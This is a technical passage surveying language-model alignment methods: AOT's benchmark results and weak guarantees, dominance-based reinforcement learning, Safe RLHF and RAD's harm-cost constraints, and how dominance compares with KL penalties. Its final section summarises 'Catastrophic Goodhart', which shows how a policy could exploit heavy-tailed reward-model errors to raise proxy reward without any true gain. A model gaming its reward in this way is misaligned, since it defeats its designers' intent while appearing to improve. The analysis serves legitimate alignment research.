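Both versions of AOT beat every competing method on every starting model, though sometimes by very little. Melnyk and colleagues repeated the Merlinite experiment with four random seeds. Unpaired AOT clearly beat DPO, averaging 48.1 with a standard deviation of 0.35, while DPO averaged 39.2 with a standard deviation of 2.35. It is hard to tell whether paired AOT is better than IPO, because they averaged 46.8 and 45.7, each with a standard deviation of about 1.5.

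With GPT-4 as the judge, the Merlinite model scored 17.1% before training, 31.3% after unpaired AOT, 29.9% after paired AOT, 27.7% after IPO, 27.4% after DPO and 24.9% after KTO. Melnyk and colleagues call their model the best of its size on the AlpacaEval leaderboard at the time, but the leaderboard of May 22, 2024, which they reproduce in their preprint, lists Storm-7B above it. Storm-7B has a length-controlled win rate of 48.9%, compared with 31.7% for their model. This rate estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's.

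The advantage also disappears on tests with fixed answers. On six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, covering science questions, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics, the Merlinite model averaged 61.4 before training, 65.0 after paired AOT, and 64.8 after unpaired AOT, DPO or KTO. AOT's advantage over DPO and KTO was therefore mainly in how often a judge preferred the model's open-ended responses.

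Melnyk and colleagues tested AOT on unpaired data from HelpSteer, which has about 35,000 examples, and BeaverTails, a safety dataset with more than 300,000. Each prompt had a single response, rated for qualities such as safety or helpfulness. They labelled a response as chosen if the sum of its ratings was above the median. DPO and IPO cannot use unpaired data, so they compared AOT only with KTO. After training on HelpSteer, AOT averaged 62.8 across the benchmarks and KTO averaged 62.6. After training on BeaverTails, AOT scored 56.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, compared with 43.5 for KTO. The two methods scored within a point of each other on the other five benchmarks.

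Larger batches raised AOT's AlpacaEval score, as expected for a method that estimates quantiles from each batch. Memory limited the batches to 35 examples per processor. Replacing ordinary sorting with a smoothed version, which lets gradients pass through the sorting step itself, changed the scores little. Paired AOT scored 43.8 with ordinary sorting and 44.3 with smoothed sorting, while unpaired AOT scored 49.2 with ordinary sorting and 48.4 with smoothed sorting.

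Lower values of β generally worked better for all the methods, so Melnyk and colleagues used 0.01 throughout. They also found that the logistic penalty worked better than a squared hinge, max(β − z, 0)², or a squared error, (β − z)². But β sets the scale of the logistic penalty, whereas in the squared penalties it is the target gap. At β = 0.01, the logistic penalty's gradient at a gap of 100 is still about half its gradient at zero. The squared hinge stops increasing a gap once it reaches 0.01, about a 1% change in a ratio of probabilities, and the squared error pulls larger gaps back toward that value. The comparison may therefore reflect how far each penalty moved the policy from its starting point more than the penalty's shape.

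### Later tests and uses

AOT's advantage over DPO was much smaller in independent tests. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. AOT won 35.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons with an older OpenAI model, DPO won 34.4% and the original model 32.9%, with standard deviations of about 1.7 points. After correction for length, AOT and DPO both scored 15.0% and the original model 16.4%, so both methods may have gained mostly by making responses longer. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, AOT did especially well on writing, but its scores dropped on coding and extracting information.

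Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 training losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*. The model generated ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the chosen and rejected responses. AOT tied for sixth place with a length-controlled win rate of 28.6%, compared with 27.9% for DPO and 22.9% for the untrained model. The best result, 29.6%, came from the paper's own method, which uses optimal transport to weight the words of two responses and does not involve dominance. IPO came last with 25.0%, although it had slightly outscored DPO in the 2024 Merlinite experiment, so the ranking of these losses evidently depends on the model, the data and the settings.

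AOT is easy to try because a widely used training tool supports it. The tool's documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, lists the paired and unpaired versions as replacements for the standard DPO loss and recommends large batches on each processor. Mroueh's *Industrial Applications of Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* reports that companies have used AOT in alignment work.

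### What a low loss guarantees

AOT penalises violations of dominance but does not forbid them. Suppose β is 1 and training raises the gap from 0 to 1 at 99% of quantiles but lowers it to −20 at the bottom 1%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, even though dominance now fails badly at the bottom. The slope of the logistic penalty never exceeds β, so the bottom 1% can have at most 1% of the largest possible influence on an update, however bad it becomes.

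Small batches also make rare values hard to compare. A batch of 35 contains none of the lowest 1% of log-ratios about 70% of the time. In those batches, the lowest values being compared are more ordinary ones, so the loss contains no direct information about the tail.

Melnyk and colleagues prove that if a policy minimises the loss on n examples, its expected loss on the whole population exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most a constant times 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the bound. However, part of the constant grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. With 60,000 examples and ten million trained parameters, the square root of the ratio of parameters to examples is about 13, so the theorem is unlikely to give a useful bound for a language model. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for all n examples sorted together, but in practice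 the algorithm sorts one small batch at a time.

According to a second part of the theorem, the expected violation under the squared shortfall shrinks to zero as the data grow, provided some available policy meets the dominance requirement. This condition holds whenever the reference policy is available, because all of its log-ratios are zero. A policy can therefore meet the requirement without learning anything from the annotators. The improvement comes from the logistic penalty, which continues to change the policy after dominance holds.

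Another weakness of the unpaired version is that it compares responses to different prompts, so the terms β log Z(x) no longer cancel and each prompt's arbitrary zero can affect the result. This matters most when some prompts are harder than others. With a single cutoff for the whole dataset, a mediocre answer to an easy question can count as chosen while the best available answer to a hard question counts as rejected. Training then makes the model less likely to give that best answer. In UltraFeedback, every prompt contributes one response to each list, so neither list contains more of the hard prompts. This may be why unpaired AOT did well there despite ignoring the pairing.

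Both versions train on a fixed set of recorded responses, with a loss that depends on how the policy's probabilities for those responses have changed. They don't compare the responses that the two policies would give, and much of a policy's behavior can lie outside the recorded set. For example, the data may contain only two of the reference policy's three possible responses to a prompt.

| Response | Value to people | Reference probability | Learned probability | Log-ratio |
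|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 8 | 20% | 10% | −0.69 |
| Rejected | 5 | 20% | 1% | −3.00 |
| Not in the data | 2 | 60% | 89% | 0.39 |

The learned policy meets both of AOT's requirements. The chosen response has a higher log-ratio than the rejected one, and the margin between them has risen from 0 to 2.3, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.10 when β = 1. But when responses are ranked by their value to people, the reference policy dominates the learned policy. The learned policy is half as likely to give the response worth 8, and its chance of giving one worth at least 5 has dropped from 40% to 11%.

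This example exaggerates a common pattern. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. Melnyk and colleagues plot the log-ratios of chosen and rejected test responses after AOT, DPO and KTO on an axis that runs from −1,000 to 0, which suggests that all three methods made most of the chosen responses less likely too. That probability must go to other responses, and the training loss does not measure their quality. The judge's scores rose in the 2024 experiments, so the new responses were apparently better on the whole, but dominance in log-ratios did not guarantee this.

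To make the learned policy's own responses dominate the reference policy's, a designer has to sample responses from both policies and score them. Chittepu and colleagues' method, RAD, reuses AOT's transport loss in reinforcement learning but replaces the log-ratios with scores from a cost model.

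## Reinforcement learning with a dominance constraint

Reinforcement learning generates new responses or runs throughout training, so a designer can keep comparing the outcomes of two policies. Cen and colleagues use these comparisons to improve a policy step by step on a single reward. Chittepu and colleagues use them to limit harm while a language model learns to be more helpful.

### Improving a policy until no step dominates

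The algorithm that Cen and colleagues propose looks for a new policy that second-order dominates the current one, adopts it, and starts again from there. It uses the average shortfall below a target. If X is the return under the new policy and Y the return under the current one, the worst violation of second-order dominance is

Ω = max over t of {E[max(t − X, 0)] − E[max(t − Y, 0)]}.

If Ω is negative, the new policy has a smaller average shortfall at every target t.

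Each target corresponds to the utility function −max(t − x, 0). It describes someone who loses one unit of value for every point below the target and doesn't care what happens above it. Finding the target with the worst violation therefore means finding the person who gains least from the new policy, or loses most. The search goes as follows:

1. Sample the same number of runs from both policies and record the returns.
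2. Sort the returns and compute both average shortfalls at each one. Between neighboring returns the difference changes in a straight line, so the worst target is always one of the observed returns.
3. Adjust the new policy to reduce its average shortfall below that target. The update is REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes the actions in a run more or less likely according to how well the run scored. Here the score is the utility of the person found in step 2.
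4. If the new policy is now ahead at every target by a set margin, make it the current policy. Otherwise return to step 1. After too many failed attempts, stop and keep the current policy.

In the first worked example, the reference policy scored 2, 4, 6 or 8 and the candidate scored 1, 5, 8 or 10. The candidate's average shortfall is a quarter of a point higher than the reference's at every target from 2 to 4, and half a point lower at a target of 8. The algorithm might therefore pick 4 as the worst target. Only the outcome of 1 is below 4, so the update makes that outcome less likely, and the candidate's gains at higher scores don't affect the update.

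The margin ensures that the search ends. Each accepted step must lower the average shortfall at every target by at least a fixed amount, and the shortfall cannot fall below zero, so the number of steps is limited. The margin also requires every target to be above the lowest possible return. At or below that return, no policy has any shortfall, so none can improve on another by the margin. The guarantee therefore covers only the chosen range of targets.

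Cen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm returns a policy that no other available policy beats by more than ε at every target. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many iterations and four times as many samples per comparison. The proof assumes that the average shortfall is a convex function of the policy's parameters, so that a search that keeps reducing the shortfall cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the best overall. This can hold when the parameters only affect how well the system does in each random case, as in choosing a portfolio of shares. In reinforcement learning, the parameters also determine which actions the policy takes, and the assumption generally fails, so the algorithm may not find a dominating policy even when one exists.

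A successful search can still stop at a mediocre policy. If the current policy always earns 2, the algorithm keeps it even when the only alternative earns 1 in 1% of cases and 100 in the rest.

The only policy experiment uses a small grid world with cliffs. The agent earns +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, and either event ends the run. Each move has some chance of going in a random direction, so the shortest route, along the edge, is riskier than a detour. Cen and colleagues adjusted the chance of slipping and the discount factor until the two routes had similar average returns. Their algorithm and ordinary REINFORCE then reached almost the same average, 0.484 and 0.479, but the REINFORCE policy fell more often and had a larger average shortfall across the targets. The algorithm therefore favors the safer route when average returns are similar, but the experiment doesn't test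 what happens when the safer route has a much lower average return.

*Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to policies with several rewards, such as speed and safety. The first-order version of its comparison uses the probability that all the rewards fall below their respective thresholds together. This is weaker than the condition in Strassen's theorem, which covers every set of outcomes closed under improvement. The paper's algorithm also reduces the worst violation relative to the current policy, and under some regularity conditions it reaches a point where no available policy improves on the current one by more than ε.

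### Safe RLHF and the average cost

Training on human preferences typically optimises a single reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* scores the two separately and aims to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit. It starts from the strictest version, which maximises the average helpfulness score while requiring every response to every prompt to have a harm score of at most 0, the boundary between safe and unsafe.

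That version is impractical. As Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, point out, it requires the cost of every possible response to stay below the limit, and this is hard to achieve with a neural network. A language model normally gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so a single unsafe response would be enough to break the rule. *Safe RLHF* therefore limits the average instead:

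maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where r is the reward, c is the cost and τ is a limit that the designer chooses.

To enforce the limit, the policy is trained to maximize r − λc, where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, though never below zero. Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0.5 the answer scores 3.5 and the refusal 2, so training favors the answer. At λ = 1 the answer scores 2 and the refusal 3, so training favors the refusal. Because λ adjusts during training, the designer doesn't have to guess in advance how to weigh reward against cost.

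Many later methods keep the limit on average cost but change how they enforce it. Du and colleagues replace reinforcement learning with a form of DPO, so they train two models instead of Safe RLHF's three (a reward model, a cost model and the policy). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and trades off reward against cost while the model is answering.

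Limiting the average cost can also improve the rest of the distribution. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF training shifted the distribution of costs downwards for Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts written to provoke harmful responses. But the limit doesn't require such a shift, because many very safe responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

### RAD's constraint

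Chittepu and colleagues call their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD. It keeps Safe RLHF's two scores and its KL penalty, but it replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between the learned policy's costs and the reference policy's costs at every quantile. Let F⁻¹ be the quantile function of the learned policy's costs and G⁻¹ that of the reference policy's. The comparison has two parts:

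gain = ∫₀¹ max(G⁻¹(p) − F⁻¹(p), 0) dp,

loss = ∫₀¹ max(F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p), 0) dp.

The gain adds up the improvements at quantiles where the learned policy has the lower cost, and the loss adds up the deteriorations everywhere else. The learned policy is safer in the sense of first-order dominance exactly when the loss is zero. RAD's constraint is

gain ≥ κ,

where κ is a target that the designer sets.

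The gain minus the loss equals the difference between the two average costs. So if the gain is at least κ, the average cost falls by at least κ minus the loss. Chittepu and colleagues state their guarantee for the case where the loss is zero, so that the average cost falls by at least κ.

### Weighting the quantiles

With equal weights, a one-point improvement among the safest responses counts as much as a one-point improvement among the most harmful. RAD lets the designer multiply each quantile's term by a weight w(p), with weights that add up to 1. This connects the method to spectral risk measures, a family of risk measures from finance that take a weighted average of the quantiles:

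ρ(X) = ∫₀¹ w(p) F⁻¹(p) dp.

For costs, the weights of a spectral risk measure must never decrease as p rises, so a worse outcome never counts for less than a better one. The mean and CVaR are both spectral risk measures. A single quantile, which finance calls value at risk (VaR), is not, because it puts all the weight on one point and none on the worse outcomes above it. RAD can still use VaR by spreading the weight over neighboring quantiles.

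Chittepu and colleagues trained seven models, each with a different weighting. The last column below gives the share of the total weight on the tenth of responses with the highest costs.

| Weighting | w(p) | Weight on the costliest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (mean) | 1 | 10% |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 0.7) / (1 − Φ(0.7)) | 14% |
| Linear | 2p | 19% |
| Power | 3p² | 27% |
| Exponential | 3e^(3p) / (e³ − 1) | 27% |
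| VaR | A bell curve centred on p = 0.9 | About 41% |
| CVaR | 10 above p = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 100% |

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The Wang weights printed in the paper add up to about 2.9 instead of 1, so the table gives rescaled weights.

For any weighting, the weighted gain minus the weighted loss equals the reduction in the corresponding risk measure. Chittepu and colleagues describe this as universal control over spectral risk measures. "Universal" is accurate for true dominance, under which no spectral risk measure can get worse. But RAD training sets a target for only one weighting, and meeting that target guarantees an improvement in the corresponding risk measure only if the weighted loss is smaller than κ. Training with the CVaR weights, for example, sets no target for average cost.

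A designer who has chosen a risk measure could also limit it directly, just as Safe RLHF limits the mean. That would be stricter than RAD's constraint with the same weights, because reducing the risk measure by κ guarantees a weighted gain of at least κ, but a weighted gain of κ doesn't guarantee any reduction in the risk measure.

### How the training works

RAD alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier λ, which rises while the gain is below κ and falls once the gain exceeds κ. It estimates the gain by sampling responses, scoring them with the cost model and computing a fixed set of N quantiles for each policy.

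Chittepu and colleagues then treat the gain as an optimal transport problem, as AOT does with its own loss. Matching a learned cost x with a reference cost y contributes max(y − x, 0). Melnyk and colleagues mostly solved such problems by sorting, whereas Chittepu and colleagues add a small bonus for spreading each cost's match over several partners. Without this bonus, a tiny change in the costs can switch the best matching abruptly, which makes the gradient jump. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the smoothed problem by starting with a table of weights exp(−C/χ) and rescaling its rows and columns in turn until each cost has the right total weight. Here C is the contribution of each possible match, and χ sets the amount of smoothing, which is slight at χ = 0.01.

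The solution shows how much the gain would change if each quantile moved. A second step has to work out how changing the policy moves the quantiles. Combining the two gives each response an adjusted reward:

r̃(x, y) + λ Σᵢ aᵢ 1(c(x, y) ≤ qᵢ),

where r̃ is the helpfulness reward minus the KL penalty, qᵢ is the learned policy's i-th cost quantile, and the indicator 1(·) is 1 if the response costs no more than qᵢ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient aᵢ is the rate at which the gain grows as qᵢ falls. Apart from the smoothing, it is 1/N at quantiles where the learned policy is already cheaper than the reference and zero where it is costlier. With weighted quantiles, w multiplies each term. REINFORCE then trains the policy on the adjusted reward, with two responses to each prompt.

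This formula uses an approximation that matters for rare disasters. The exact gradient divides each quantile's term by the density of costs there, which is high where many responses have similar costs and low in a sparse tail. Chittepu and colleagues drop the density because it is unknown. With a single quantile, this changes only the step size, but with many, it also changes their relative weights, and quantiles in sparse tails lose the most weight.

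Suppose the learned policy has lower costs than the reference at every quantile and the weights are equal. A response's safety bonus is then λ times the share of the policy's responses with at least as high a cost, so it depends only on the response's rank. The response with the highest cost in a large batch gets a bonus close to zero whether that cost is 50 or 500. With the density included, the bonus would fall by λ for every extra point of cost, as in Safe RLHF, and a response with a cost of 500 would score 450λ lower than one with a cost of 50. RAD's update can therefore be less sensitive than Safe RLHF's to the size of an extreme cost, although it may also be less affected by a cost model's occasional extreme errors.

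### Results on safety and helpfulness

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on the Alpaca instruction dataset and used the result as the reference policy. They trained the reward and cost models on comparisons from the BeaverTails dataset. They set RAD's target κ to 10. Because the reference's average cost was about 0, they set Safe RLHF's limit to −10 to target the same average improvement. They ran each method with three random seeds.

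On test prompts from BeaverTails, the cost model classified 55% of the reference's responses and 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe. The table compares the RAD models with Safe RLHF. A positive net gain (gain minus loss) means that the RAD model had the lower average cost or, in the last column, the lower value of its own risk measure. The paper doesn't normalise the weights in these figures, so the figures aren't in points of cost and their sizes are hard to compare between weightings.

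| RAD model | Safe responses | Net gain over Safe RLHF, equal weights | Net gain over Safe RLHF, own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | +7.92 ± 11.23 |
| VaR | 88% ± 10 | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 |
| CVaR | 97% ± 0 | −12.54 ± 2.80 | +56.61 ± 10.39 |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | +5.74 ± 5.00 | +27.91 ± 14.99 |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | −3.50 ± 6.34 | +9.45 ± 8.67 |
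| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | +8.18 ± 11.04 | +22.16 ± 10.04 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the three seeds. RAD produced more safe responses than the baselines under five of the seven weightings, though Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. The uniform model, which applies the constraint without extra weight on the tail, did about as well as Safe RLHF and varied much more between seeds. The VaR model did worse.

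Weighting the tail changed the shape of the cost distribution. The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a clearly lower average over its costliest tenth, so neither policy dominates the other. The power model showed the same pattern, but its differences were close to the noise. The VaR and linear models were slightly worse than Safe RLHF even under their own weights, though these differences were within the noise.

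All the RAD models beat the reference on helpfulness, according to the reward model. The VaR, CVaR and linear models won fewer of these comparisons than Safe RLHF did, and the other four won about as many. The remaining unsafe responses were concentrated on prompts where the model was also less helpful than the reference. The exponential model's responses, for example, were safe 98% of the time on prompts where they earned a higher reward than the reference's, and 66% of the time on the others. Safe RLHF had a similar split, 96% and 61%, but the gap was smaller for the CVaR model, at 98% and 92%.

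It is unclear exactly what "safe" means in these results. Chittepu and colleagues write that they trained the cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, but also that they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which adds safe and unsafe labels. Without those labels, a cost of 0 would be an arbitrary boundary between safe and unsafe. They also used the same cost model for training and evaluation.

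The models were also tested on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. None of the models had trained on these prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for each model in the left column.

| Model | Against the reference: win / tie / loss | Against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
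| Uniform | 67.1 / 7.8 / 25.1 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| VaR | 76.6 / 10.6 / 12.7 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8 |
| CVaR | 72.9 / 15.7 / 11.4 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| Linear | 75.3 / 12.3 / 12.4 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 |
| Wang | 67.3 / 13.4 / 19.3 | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5 |
| Exponential | 74.7 / 12.6 / 12.7 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |
| Power | 71.0 / 14.8 / 14.1 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |
| Safe RLHF | 68.1 / 20.4 / 11.5 | – |

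Every trained model was far better than the reference. The power model had the clearest advantage over Safe RLHF, because its win rate was about ten points higher than its loss rate and both varied by only two or three points between seeds. The exponential model's lead was nearly as large but varied more between seeds. The uniform and Wang models lost to Safe RLHF slightly more often than they beat it, and the uniform model lost to the reference more than twice as often as Safe RLHF did. The power and exponential weightings have the best record across these comparisons for adding safety without giving up helpfulness. But the judge only chose the less harmful response in each pair, so the win rates don't measure how bad the worst responses were.

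The experiments also changed more than the constraint. Safe RLHF used its original algorithm, PPO, which trains an additional network to predict future scores, and settings published for a 7-billion-parameter model. RAD used REINFORCE, which needs no such network, and ran on two graphics processors instead of four. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the algorithm, which could be tested by training with REINFORCE under both constraints.

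### Gains don't rule out losses

RAD's constraint sets a minimum for the gain but doesn't limit the loss. Suppose the reference's cost is always 0, and a new policy has a cost of −20 in 90% of cases and +50 in the other 10%. Its gain is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which exceeds the target of 10, so it satisfies the constraint even though 10% of its responses have a cost 50 points higher than any of the reference's.

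The table applies three requirements to this policy and several others, all compared with the same reference.

| New policy's cost | Gain | Loss | Mean | Gain of at least 10 | Mean of −10 or less | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (a copy of the reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Always −5 | 5 | 0 | −5 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Always −12 | 12 | 0 | −12 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
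| −20 in 90% of cases, +50 in 10% | 18 | 5 | −13 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| −20 in 90% of cases, +250 in 10% | 18 | 25 | +7 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The last policy satisfies RAD's constraint, but Safe RLHF's limit rejects it because its average cost is higher than the reference's. With equal weights and matched targets, any policy that meets Safe RLHF's limit also satisfies RAD's constraint. The gain equals the fall in average cost plus the loss, and the loss can't be negative, so if the average falls by at least 10, the gain must be at least 10. The unweighted constraint in RAD is therefore weaker than the limit on average cost that it replaces.

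Putting more weight on the tail helps, but the same problem can recur inside the tail. The CVaR weights count only the costliest tenth of cases, so both policies with a cost of −20 in 90% of cases have a weighted gain of zero and fail. But a policy with a cost of −30 in 99% of cases and +500 in the other 1% passes. Costs fall by 30 points in nine tenths of its costliest tenth, so its weighted gain is 27, even though its CVaR rises from 0 to 23.

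Chittepu and colleagues recognise that the guarantee depends on the loss, which they call the reverse violation. They respond that the gain increases as training proceeds, while the loss shrinks and typically approaches zero near convergence. This is plausible when the reference is as unsafe as theirs, since a policy that learns to avoid harmful responses is likely to lower its costs almost everywhere. But the constraint doesn't require the loss to shrink. Once the gain exceeds κ, the multiplier λ falls, which weakens the pressure to reduce costs while the reward for helpfulness stays the same. The quantiles where the policy is worse than the reference also add nothing to the safety bonus. In the example with a cost of −20 or +50, lowering the +50 to +5 would earn no extra bonus.

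The published results don't show whether the losses vanished, because they give only the gain minus the loss. The uniform model's net gain over the reference was 147.12, which could be a gain of 147.12 with no loss, or a gain of 160 with a loss of about 13. The share of responses with unsafe scores fell sharply, so the dominance condition held at that one threshold. The CVaR model also lowered the average cost of the costliest tenth relative to the reference. However, the costliest 1% could still have worsened. Reporting the gain and the loss separately, or plotting the two sets of quantiles, would have shown whether any losses remained on the test prompts.

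A designer who wants dominance itself can require the loss to stay below a small tolerance and set a separate target for the average cost. Swapping the two policies in the same transport calculation gives this loss. A copy of the reference would then meet the dominance requirement, and the target for the average would still push the learner to improve. But the tolerance would have to be very small to exclude rare disasters, because a policy that raises the cost of one response in a thousand by 500 points has a loss of only 0.5.

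## Dominance compared with a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far a policy's behavior moves from the reference policy's, while a dominance requirement limits how the outcomes may change, regardless of the behavior that produces them. Most training of language models on human feedback uses the KL penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it was still the most popular way to restrain a policy in 2026, and many proposed alternatives soon disappeared.

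For a given prompt, the KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is the average log of the probability ratio π/π_ref over the learned policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

### The exact optimum already dominates

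Training with a KL penalty of strength β maximises E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref). The best policy is the one from which DPO starts,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The policy π* is the unique maximiser because the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) notes that the solution has the same form if the designer caps the divergence instead of penalising it.

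This policy first-order dominates the reference policy on the reward r. Its probability ratio to the reference, exp(r/β)/Z, depends only on the reward and rises with it, passing 1 at a break-even reward of β log Z. If a threshold t is below break-even, every response that scores t or less is less likely than under the reference, so F(t) ≤ G(t). If t is at or above break-even, every response that scores more than t is more likely, so again F(t) ≤ G(t). The argument holds at each prompt, so it gives conditional dominance and therefore pooled dominance.

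Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy gives each with probability 1/3, and β is 1. The optimal policy weights them by 1, e and e², which sum to 11.11.

| Reward | Reference | KL optimum | Ratio | Best of two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.27 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.73 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 2.00 | 0.556 |

The chance of scoring 1 or less falls from 67% to 33%, and the mean reward rises from 1 to 1.58. The KL divergence is about 0.27 nats, so the objective, mean reward minus KL divergence, is 1.31. Copying the reference policy gives an objective of 1, and always choosing the best response gives 2 − log 3, or about 0.90.

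A weaker KL penalty gives an optimal policy that dominates the one under a stronger penalty, because the ratio between their probabilities also rises with reward. The same proof works for any policy whose probability ratio to the reference never falls as reward rises. This includes the optimum under forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives this optimum, whose ratio to the reference is proportional to 1/(c − r), where r is the reward and c is a constant above the highest reward.

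Best-of-N sampling has the same property without any training. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. The returned score is at most t only if all N scores are, so its distribution function is G(t)ᴺ. Since G(t) is between 0 and 1, G(t)ᴺ ≤ G(t) at every threshold. Mroueh proves this dominance and, under a condition on how rewards relate to responses, bounds the KL divergence by log N − (N − 1)/N. For two samples the bound is 0.19 nats, and the actual divergence in the table's example is 0.16.

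*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a softer version of best-of-N that chooses among the N responses at random, with weights exp(r/β), where r is a response's score. Whatever the other samples are, a response with a higher score is more likely to be chosen, so this version also dominates the reference policy.

### When the requirement changes anything

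Requiring dominance on the reward that training already optimises therefore adds nothing to an exact optimum. It can still reject policies in three situations.

The most important case involves a cost separate from the reward. Suppose the response with a reward of 2 also has a harm cost of 10, and the other responses have no harm cost. The policy that maximizes reward under a KL penalty raises the chance of that cost from 33% to 67%. A dominance requirement on cost would rule out this policy.

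Training can also stop short of the optimum. A policy that gives the three responses with probabilities 0.34, 0.10 and 0.56 has an objective value of 1.04, higher than the reference policy's 1. But it scores 0 slightly more often than the reference policy, so it fails first-order dominance.

Finally, the learner may be unable to adjust its behavior to each prompt. Suppose a small model must use the same mix of two styles on two equally common prompts. The first style scores 3 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, while the second style scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. If the reference policy uses each style half the time and β is 1, the best available policy under the KL penalty uses the first style 73% of the time. On the second prompt, the chance of scoring 1 drops from 50% to 27%. The policy still dominates the reference when scores are pooled across prompts, but not on the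 second prompt alone.

### Closeness without safety, and safety without closeness

A policy can be very close to the reference policy in KL and much more dangerous. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million responses, and the learned policy causes one once in a thousand but otherwise behaves in the same way. The KL divergence is

0.001 × log(1,000) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats.

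This is about one forty-fifth of the divergence in the three-response example. With that example's 0.27 nats, the disaster rate could reach almost 3%. The KL divergence stays low because it multiplies the log of the ratio by the new probability, which is still small. A dominance requirement on a cost that registers the disaster would rule out any increase in the disaster rate.

Dominance allows behavior to change completely. Suppose the reference policy writes many different poems, and a learned policy always returns the highest-scoring poem. The learned policy dominates the reference policy, but if the reference policy writes that poem with probability about e⁻⁶⁹ (a hundred words, each with probability 1/2), the KL divergence is about 69 nats. If the reference policy could never produce the poem, the divergence is infinite.

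Designers often want a policy to stay close to the reference for reasons that the score doesn't capture. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats a small KL divergence as a sign that the model keeps its core capabilities. Reward models are also more reliable on responses like those they were trained on, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference can produce nonsense that scores well.

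### Catastrophic Goodhart

Even a strong KL penalty can fail to limit the effect of errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as we like and a KL divergence from the first as small as we like. They construct it by choosing a high threshold t and scaling up the probability of rewards above t until it totals c/t, where c is a fixed number.

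For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1, so its mean is 2. Rewards above 10,000 have a probability of one in a hundred million and average 20,000. Raising that probability to one in a thousand increases the mean to about 22, with a KL divergence of only 0.0105 nats. If we instead raise the probability of rewards above a million to one in a hundred thousand, the mean is again about 22, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

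A language model can follow this recipe if the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have proxy reward that grows without limit while their KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero and their true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

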